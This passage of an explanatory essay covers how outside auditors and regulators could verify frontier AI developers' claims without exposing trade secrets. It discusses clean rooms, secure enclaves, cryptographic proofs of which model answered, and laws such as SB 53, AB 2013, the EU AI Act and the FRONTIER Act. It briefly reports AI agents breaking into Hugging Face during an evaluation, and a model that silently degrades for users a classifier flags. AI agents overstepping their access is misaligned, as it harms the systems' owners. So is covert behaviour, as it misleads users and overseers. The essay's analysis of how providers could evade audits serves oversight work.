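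| 4. Very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level one, an auditor would typically conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Even this level of access isn't guaranteed. Goyal and colleagues point out that when METR investigated the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, it was limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

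At level two, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and compares written policies with what staff did. This can expose sloppy work and some selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic resembled this level in length and in its use of staff interviews, though METR had only limited access to the company's systems.

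The audit becomes likely to catch most concealment only at level three. By then the developer has shown the auditor its weights, its training data and its records of computing power, which amount to most of the method. An honest fund manager in Madoff's position, by contrast, could have proved that the shares existed without explaining how he chose them. An AI developer can prove a test score that way, but under this scheme it can't earn high assurance about its whole operation while keeping its method from the auditor. It could still keep the method from everyone else, since the public would receive only a summary or a redacted report.

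Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to count it against a company when the company refuses access without a good reason, as standards for financial audits already do. A company that disagrees with an auditor about access could go to an independent mediator.

### Clean rooms and supervised access

A developer that agrees to show its method to an auditor still has to limit what information gets out. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that outlasts the evaluation. It describes a standoff in which developers restrict access because of these risks and evaluators then lack the information to do their job. The paper draws on workshops with AI companies, evaluators and security specialists, and the Royal United Services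 Institute, a British defence think tank, published it with support from Google.

Black-box access also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to extract a model's training data, work out some of its characteristics or train a cheaper copy.

Companies negotiating a merger have a similar problem, because each needs to examine the other's secrets while the deal could still fail and leave them competitors. They often keep the sensitive files in a clean room, which is an isolated office or computer system. A small "clean team" reads the files and stays out of any business decision that the knowledge could improperly influence.

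An AI developer could put its training records in such a room and let two members of the audit team read them without making copies. The auditors might report that they had found no test questions in the training data, and the developer would check the report for secrets before it left the room. The report would be good evidence about the files in the room, but the auditors couldn't tell whether the developer had left any out. They would also remember what they had read, so a confidentiality agreement would still matter. The work would probably be slow, since the auditors couldn't freely consult colleagues outside.

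Supervised on-site access lets auditors work with live systems instead of a fixed set of files. The developer gives them monitored computers or a desk in its offices. It can also show one auditor the training data and another the model's internals, so that neither could rebuild the whole method. But some problems may be visible only to a person who sees both.

Supervision also creates a risk for the auditor. A developer that records the auditor's screen learns the auditor's private test questions and could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues say that a secure testing environment should prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests. A developer can reasonably check what an auditor takes away, but it has much less reason to see the questions in advance.

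A company can best protect its methods by keeping the audit in-house. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal auditors who report to the board and can in principle see everything. This reduces the chance of a leak but raises doubts about independence. According to Markopolos, Madoff took in-house auditing to an extreme by telling an investor that only a relative of his could audit the firm. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining internal and external auditing, with an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see.

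### Secure computing environments

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner read the data inside. An auditor could use one to test a model without seeing it or showing the developer the test questions. Both sides would first agree on the program, and then the developer would load its encrypted model and the auditor would load the encrypted questions. The chip would release only the agreed result, such as a score, and an attestation, which is a signed statement of which program it had run.

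Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Running the largest models this way would be harder because they need many chips working together.

Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that this approach relies on the chip being secure, because a flaw could let someone fake the attestation or read the secrets. An auditor who trusts the chipmaker gets strong evidence that the agreed program ran and produced the reported score.

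The auditor still has to know that the developer loaded the right material. If the program searches the training data for 1,000 secret test questions and finds none, the questions weren't in the data the developer loaded, but the developer might have removed them before loading it. The SEC made a similar mistake in 1992, when it accepted DTC's records from Madoff instead of getting them from DTC.

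A "proof of training" would close this gap by linking a finished model to the data and computing power that produced it. Brundage and colleagues include such proofs in level three, which they thought might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

### Proving which model gave an answer

An auditor can spend months testing a model and still not know whether customers are using the same one. A company could save money by serving a smaller model, or a compressed version of the one it advertises. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adds that a company could shorten the model's reasoning or reuse an old answer to a similar question, and that customers can't detect occasional substitutions from the text alone.

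In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a cryptographic answer to this problem. Anthropic built the prototype, FlashProve, with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It works in four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights.
2. A user sends a prompt and receives a reply.
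3. The provider generates a proof that the committed weights produced the reply.
4. The user's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint, without seeing the weights.

The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning the secret behind it. This is the closest equivalent in AI so far to a custodian's confirmation, and it is better in one respect, because the user doesn't have to trust a custodian.

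Checking a proof takes much less computing power than making one. The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) is about 19 megabytes. An ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Making the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. But *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that producing the proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. FlashProve still processes 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds on one chip, while the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours.

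Few companies would pay that much to prove every reply, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample. If each proof took 80 times the GPU time of a normal reply, proving one reply in 1,000 would raise the provider's total GPU time by 8 percent. If the provider had secretly used a cheaper model for 5 percent of requests, and every such reply failed the check, 60 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. The auditor would have to choose the sample after the provider had replied. Otherwise the provider could use the advertised model only for the requests it knew it would have to prove.

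FlashProve isn't yet strict enough for this calculation to hold. Solberg, who developed a rival system called Sable, explains that by default a proof checks only the token that follows the text in the request. A cheaper model might well have chosen the same token. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but less strictly. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices that models often make between likely tokens, and it will still pass a reply that the provider has cut short.

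FlashProve also uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies normally run their models with decimals and small rounding errors. In tests, the most likely next token differed between its version of the model and the usual 16-bit version 6.8 percent of the time on one set of text and 9.4 percent on another. An honest company that served the usual version might therefore be unable to prove some of its replies. *FlashProve-Next* sets the goal of proving what a company runs in its normal number format and with all its usual shortcuts.

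Sable checks a whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops. Solberg puts the cost at 41 to 50 times that of computing the same tokens, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But Sable's proofs are hundreds of megabytes in size and gradually reveal the weights, which would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, and a developer that wants to protect its weights would need something like FlashProve.

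Faster proofs provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks random parts of the computation instead of all of it, which cuts the time needed to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds. A provider that altered only a small part of the computation would be more likely to escape such a check.

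The software itself also needs checking. The FlashProve team wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, formal protocol and working code all match. Constantin quotes Anthropic describing the project as "intermediate progress".

Even a perfect proof of this kind would show only which model replied. A developer could train a model on the answers to a safety test, publish the model's fingerprint and prove that customers were getting that model. In the same way, a custodian can confirm that a client owns shares in a company without knowing whether the company is any good. The proof would still make an evaluator's findings more useful, because customers would know the findings applied to the model they were using.

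A fixed set of weights can also behave differently for different customers. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable that the model's performance would silently get worse if a classifier detected someone using it to develop advanced language models, which its terms prohibited. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* uses this case to argue that companies should guarantee how a model behaves in use as well as how they intend to train it. A proof about the weights would expose a switch to another model but might not expose a change in the hidden instructions that a company sends with the user's prompt.

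### Finding results that a developer left out

Testing the model cannot show that a developer has reported all its results. Rerunning a published test helps if the developer ran it ten times and published a lucky score, because the auditor's own attempts will usually come out lower. But if the developer ran ten different tests and published only the best one, the auditor will get the same score and learn nothing about the other nine.

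The auditor would need a full list of the tests and some reason to believe the list was complete. Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling the company's logs at random and comparing its public documents with its private ones. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found doubts in the private version that the public one lacked. Tamper-evident logs would make it hard to delete a bad result unnoticed, but they can't record a test that someone ran on an unmonitored computer.

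Computing records could help an auditor find such a test. If a developer's chips did 100 units of work last month and its logs account for 80, the auditor can ask about the other 20. This works best for large training runs, but a safety test might use a tiny fraction of one unit, which would be easy to miss among rounding errors and routine work. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors can find hidden jobs that small only at level four. They also propose protected channels and cash rewards for whistleblowers, because the employee who ran the missing test would know about it even if the logs didn't show it.

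## When the law lets a trade secret be kept from an inspector

An auditor who suspects a developer has left out a test can ask to see the developer's logs. Whether the developer may refuse depends largely on who asks. A company can nearly always turn down a journalist or a nonprofit evaluator, but refusing a regulator is often illegal, and in some industries regulators routinely read a company's most valuable secrets. The law protects those secrets by controlling who sees them and punishing anyone who passes them on.

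| Secret | Who may see it | What keeps them quiet |
|---|---|---|
| An investment firm's strategy and records | SEC examiners | A federal ban on revealing what they learn, with a few exceptions |
| A trading firm's source code (the written instructions of its software) | Derivatives regulators with a subpoena | A federal ban on publishing trade secrets |
| How a company makes a medicine | Reviewers and inspectors at the Food and Drug Administration | Criminal penalties |
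| How sentencing software calculates a score (*State v. Loomis*) | Nobody outside the company | No duty needed |
| The source code of DNA software (*State v. Pickett*) | The defence's experts | A court order |

### Investment firms and their trading code

American law lets the SEC examine the records of a registered investment adviser or broker at any time, and the firm can't refuse on the grounds that its strategy is a trade secret. Clients can't check what happens to the savings they hand over, so Congress gave that job to the SEC and, in exchange, restricted what its examiners may reveal. Congress specifically listed trading strategies, research methods and software among the information in private fund advisers' reports that the SEC must keep from the public.

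The rule failed with Madoff because the examiners hardly used their powers. His conduct still illustrates what the law does and doesn't allow. He broke no disclosure rule when he told an investor that its accountants couldn't come in, but he committed perjury when he lied to the SEC under oath.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, tried to go further in 2015. It proposed that firms using automated trading archive their source code and open the archive to CFTC and Justice Department staff on request. Staff would not have needed a subpoena, a formal demand that the recipient can contest in court. The archive would have helped investigators work out what an algorithm had done during a market disruption.

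Trading firms objected that source code can reveal a whole strategy, including trades the firm hasn't made yet, and that a government agency might not keep it safe. In 2016 the CFTC offered to require either a subpoena or a vote of its commissioners before staff could see any code. Critics still objected, and in 2020 the agency dropped the plan and adopted general principles that require exchanges to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading. Investigators can still subpoena source code when they suspect wrongdoing.

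In August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because a technician had failed to copy new software onto one of its eight servers. The problem came from an old program still on that server, so an inspector who read only the new software would have missed it. Someone checking how Knight installed and tested its software would have had a better chance of finding it.

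### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how it makes the drug, including the ingredients, the manufacturing steps and the tests for purity. The FDA needs this information because a small change in manufacturing can contaminate a drug or alter how it works. The law bars the agency from publishing the method, and an agency employee who reveals a trade secret can go to prison.

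A drug company's supplier can keep its method secret even from the drug company by filing the details directly with the FDA. The drug company then relies on the file without reading it. A firm that sells training data could similarly show its methods to an AI regulator without showing them to the developer that buys the data.

The drug's maker must also let inspectors into the factory. Since 2012 American law has treated a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, limits or refuses an inspection, and selling an adulterated drug is illegal. The FDA therefore doesn't have to prove that a refusal conceals something dangerous.

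Full disclosure of a method doesn't prevent every fraud. In the 1980s the American company Vitarine won approval for a generic blood-pressure drug after submitting the brand-name version for testing in place of its own. The FDA had Vitarine's description of how it made its drug, but the test results were for the brand-name drug. An AI developer could do something similar by giving evaluators one model and customers another. Several FDA employees also pleaded guilty to taking illegal payments from generic-drug makers in that period, so not everyone allowed to see the secrets was trustworthy.

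### Software used in criminal cases

Courts have been less consistent. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that rated him a high risk. The rating came from COMPAS, a program whose maker, Northpointe, kept secret how it weighed the answers to its questionnaire. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the program had calculated it.

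The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits, including the secrecy. But a warning doesn't help a judge work out whether a particular score is wrong. One justice complained that the court didn't understand the program well enough.

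The same year, the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with the later records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45 percent of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. ProPublica found the disparity without the formula, but it needed thousands of scores and outcomes, which one defendant would struggle to collect.

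In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered a company to show its source code to the defence in a murder case. Prosecutors had used the company's program, TrueAllele, to link Corey Pickett to DNA from a weapon. The company had offered to let an expert read the code under strict supervision, but the defence said those terms made a proper review impossible. The court's protective order bound the experts to secrecy but did not let the company set all the conditions.

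The court had reason to think that outsiders might find something undisclosed. In an earlier federal case, a judge had ordered New York City's crime laboratory to give the defence the code for its own DNA program, and the defence's expert found an undisclosed function that dropped some of the data from the calculation. The laboratory maintained that its results were sound.

*Loomis* and *Pickett* don't directly contradict each other, because American courts apply looser rules of evidence at sentencing than at trial. But *Pickett* is the better guide for AI auditing. Under *Pickett*, secrecy can justify limiting what an expert may do with the code, but not excluding the expert.

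### What California requires of AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report when it releases a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

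The law doesn't give the state or an outside auditor a right to inspect anything. The release report must disclose whether outside evaluators took part, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Developers can also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

A developer that redacts a document must describe and justify the redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. It doesn't have to send the original to the state, so an official who doubted a redaction would probably have to open an investigation and demand the document.

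SB 53 lets a developer withhold trade secrets, but it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and makes a large developer liable for breaking its own published framework. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. For example, a developer may withhold how it trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't claim to have tested those refusals if it hasn't.

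Incident reports go to the state in confidence, normally within 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the reports are exempt from California's public-records law, although the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That could be a lot of people, so a developer could reasonably worry about leaks.

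The duty to report is also narrow. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of the most serious AI security incidents of the year, but according to Goyal and colleagues, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, and nobody was hurt.

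### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

Another California law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day but has no exemption for trade secrets. It requires developers whose generative AI is available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) lists topics the summary must cover, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law covers models released as far back as 2022.

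Elon Musk's company xAI, later renamed SpaceXAI, sued California over its AI training transparency law on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a brief summary, which it said revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that complying fully with the law would reveal them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published summaries. In the appeal, xAI compares its information to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compare the summary to an ingredient label (Swift, 2026, *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*).

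One of xAI's claims is that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. The claim has two versions:

- The law seizes the secret outright, as if the state had taken someone's land to build a road. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which a company has won this argument over a trade secret.
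- The law damages the secret so badly that it amounts to a taking. Courts then weigh the economic harm, the public purpose of the rule, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it.

Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would reveal much. A developer can say that it filters its data without disclosing the rule it uses. The summary could still help outsiders judge, for instance, whether a model had seen the answers to a public test. He allows that confidential disclosure to a regulator might satisfy part of the public interest, which is a fair point for xAI. But a consumer choosing between two chatbots can't use information that only a regulator has seen.

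On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. To get a suspension, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. Bernal found its property claim too vague, because the company had described what AI companies in general might do without alleging that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. xAI may still have a secret, since describing one in a public lawsuit is awkward, although courts can accept the details under seal.

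The company's stronger claim concerns free speech. American courts treat a law that makes a company publish something as a regulation of its speech, and they apply one of three tests to it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes these tests. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. An intermediate test applies to speech connected with a sale and requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test covers factual and uncontroversial disclosures, such as many product warnings, and most laws pass it.

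Bernal chose the intermediate test. He thought the summaries would probably help people compare AI products, so they counted as commercial speech. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he hesitated to use the lenient test because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, which was not enough to suspend the law.

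The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and filed its opening brief in May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). In July the Knight Institute backed California in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems. At the end of that month, the appeal was still pending and the law was in force.

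Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for a group that filed a brief supporting California, thinks the state will probably win. Even if it does, companies would find it easier to challenge and delay the next law if the court applies a stricter test.

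Other rulings suggest how a legislature might avoid the problem. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. The Ninth Circuit blocked it because it made companies give opinions about what was harmful. The reports were for state officials and exempt from public release, so confidentiality alone doesn't overcome a free-speech objection. A rule requiring a developer to hand over its existing test logs should be less open to that objection than one requiring it to give its opinion of how dangerous its model is.

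### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives officials much more power to inspect AI developers than California's laws do. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from a company that provides a general-purpose model, and can test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. For these tests, it can request access through the ordinary interface or deeper technical access, including to source code.

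These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses a formal demand or gives false information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

In return, the Act requires the officials and experts involved to keep trade secrets and source code confidential and to ask only for data they strictly need. Obtaining a developer's training method doesn't entitle the Commission to publish it, but the developer still can't refuse a lawful demand by saying that the method is proprietary.

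A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each covered model. They may redact these documents only where national security law requires it, but they can remove sensitive details from the summaries they publish. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator.

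OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, which broke no law because a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. xAI accepted confidential reporting to the AI Office but is fighting public disclosure in California, which fits its claim that its concern is competitors.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

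No US federal law gives auditors comparable access to AI developers, but Congress is considering a bill that would. A bipartisan group introduced it in July 2026, and the House sent it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since revised it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it was one of three serious proposals on advanced AI as of 4 December, and none of the three would override stronger state laws.

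The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety framework. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a government-licensed organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough.

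Both kinds of auditor would have a right to see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, as far as reasonably necessary. A developer could still protect its secrets by making the yearly auditor work on its premises, forbidding copying and restricting notes. For the licensed organisations, any such restrictions would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the organisation would have to describe in its report any important limit on what it saw. The government would therefore very likely find out if a developer used a no-notes rule to make an audit impossible.

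The licensed organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Unlike Anthropic with METR's 2025 review, the developer would have no chance to press for changes first, though it would still choose and pay the organisation. The government could revoke the organisation's licence if it lost its independence or approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected.

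The bill would let developers redact what they publish on much the same grounds as California's SB 53, but unlike SB 53, it would require them to send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department official in charge. Another clause conflicts with this by giving the same official access to the yearly audit report only in redacted form. Congress would need to resolve the conflict if it wanted the government to be able to check a developer's redactions.

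The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, even if no one is hurt. The definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it.

The technology industry group NetChoice objected in June that an earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. The confidentiality rules in the July text partly address this objection, but an auditor could still break them.

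### Employees who disclose secrets

An employee may know about a hidden test that no inspector knows about, but reporting it could mean revealing a trade secret. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can't be held liable for this under federal or state trade-secret law. The Act also protects them if they include the secret in a court filing made under seal.

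The protection doesn't cover telling a journalist or METR, because neither is a government body or the employee's lawyer. It also applies only to suspected lawbreaking, so an engineer who reports a badly designed safety test may not be protected, since such a test is often legal. SB 53 widens the protection in practice by making it illegal in California for a large developer to break its own safety framework. An employee who reports such a breach is therefore reporting a suspected violation of law.

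SB 53 also forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to handle serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A programmer in another department who finds the same evidence has less protection under this part of the law.

An employee with a good defence under the federal immunity may still have to go through part of a lawsuit to use it, which can be expensive. In a 2016 Massachusetts case, the insurer Unum sued an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. The employee cited the immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the case at the start because nobody had yet established what he had taken or why. The judge also ordered him to return the documents.

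Employees also may not know their rights. The Act requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, but the only penalty for leaving it out is that the employer can't claim extra damages and legal fees from that employee. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

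### Should an inspector see everything?

The best argument for full access is that an inspector can't tell whether a document is relevant without reading it, and a developer could label an embarrassing test result a trade secret. Medicine shows that full access can work. Drug companies have given the FDA their manufacturing methods for decades and still spend billions developing new ones, so confidential disclosure evidently hasn't destroyed the value of their secrets.

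Secrets do leak from governments, however. In 2016 hackers broke into the system that companies use to file documents with the SEC, and the agency later accused traders of making at least $4.1 million from stolen earnings reports. An FDA chemist, Cheng Yi Liang, made more than $3.7 million by trading shares on confidential information about drug approvals and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2012. In both cases people profited from information that companies had to give the government, though neither case involved a manufacturing method.

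The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each inspector who sees a training method has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 2 percent with four inspectors and nearly 10 percent with 20. A regulator can reduce the risk by limiting access to a few people, and by checking less sensitive records first and asking for the method only if it finds a discrepancy.

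A government could also misuse a secret without leaking it. Part of the dispute in *Monsanto* was that regulators could consider one pesticide company's data when deciding on a competitor's application. An AI regulator might pass a training method to a military laboratory, or threaten an inspection to punish a company that had criticised the president. Limits on how officials may use information help prevent them from passing it on. A company threatened with an abusive inspection needs a judge who can reject the demand. In a 2015 case about hotel guest registers, the US Supreme Court held that a business must generally be able to seek such a review before the government punishes it for refusing.

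National security can be a reason either to withhold methods from an inspector or to allow inspection. A regulator holding the methods of five leading developers would be an obvious target for foreign spies. A government may also not want another country's officials to see how its companies build advanced models, as the White House showed when it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back models from British testers. But only a government may have staff with the security clearance to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. This favours inspection by a small cleared team rather than a commercial auditor, at least for weapons tests.

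The property argument is much weaker against confidential inspection than against publication. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found that the government might owe compensation for revealing data it had promised to keep secret, but not for revealing data the company submitted after the law had warned that disclosure was possible. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on cigarette ingredients because it let the state publish the tobacco companies' ingredient lists. The companies were already giving such lists to the federal government in confidence.

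Most of these objections are therefore reasons to restrict copying, publication and other uses of what inspectors see, not reasons to let the developer choose what to show. Leaked weights from a frontier model would do far more damage than a leaked pill recipe, because a thief could run the model immediately. An inspector should therefore need a specific reason to copy the weights. Reading the training logs on the developer's own computers is much less risky.

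### When a refusal breaks the law

| Request | What a refusal means |
|---|---|
| METR asks to inspect training records | Lawful, unless the developer has agreed to it in a contract |
| A reader asks for text redacted under SB 53 | Lawful if the redaction has a permitted reason and the developer explains it |
| California requires a report on a critical safety incident | A breach, since trade secrecy doesn't excuse silence |
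| California requires a summary of training data | A breach while AB 2013 stands, even if the summary contains a trade secret |
| The EU's AI Office formally demands documents or access to a model | A breach, with a possible fine |
| A judge orders access to source code under a protective order | A breach of the order |
| An auditor asks for unredacted records under the FRONTIER Act | Lawful now; a breach if Congress passes the July text |

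A company that challenges a demand in court may be acting in good faith. Honest firms fight rules they consider unfair, and xAI published a partial summary while it sued. A refusal is more suspicious if the company loses in court and still won't comply, or if it won't let an inspector read the material in confidence even though that would meet its stated objection.

A refusal can be lawful and still need explaining. Anthropic had the legal right to turn down the House of Commons committee's request in December, but that doesn't explain why it didn't offer a confidential reading.
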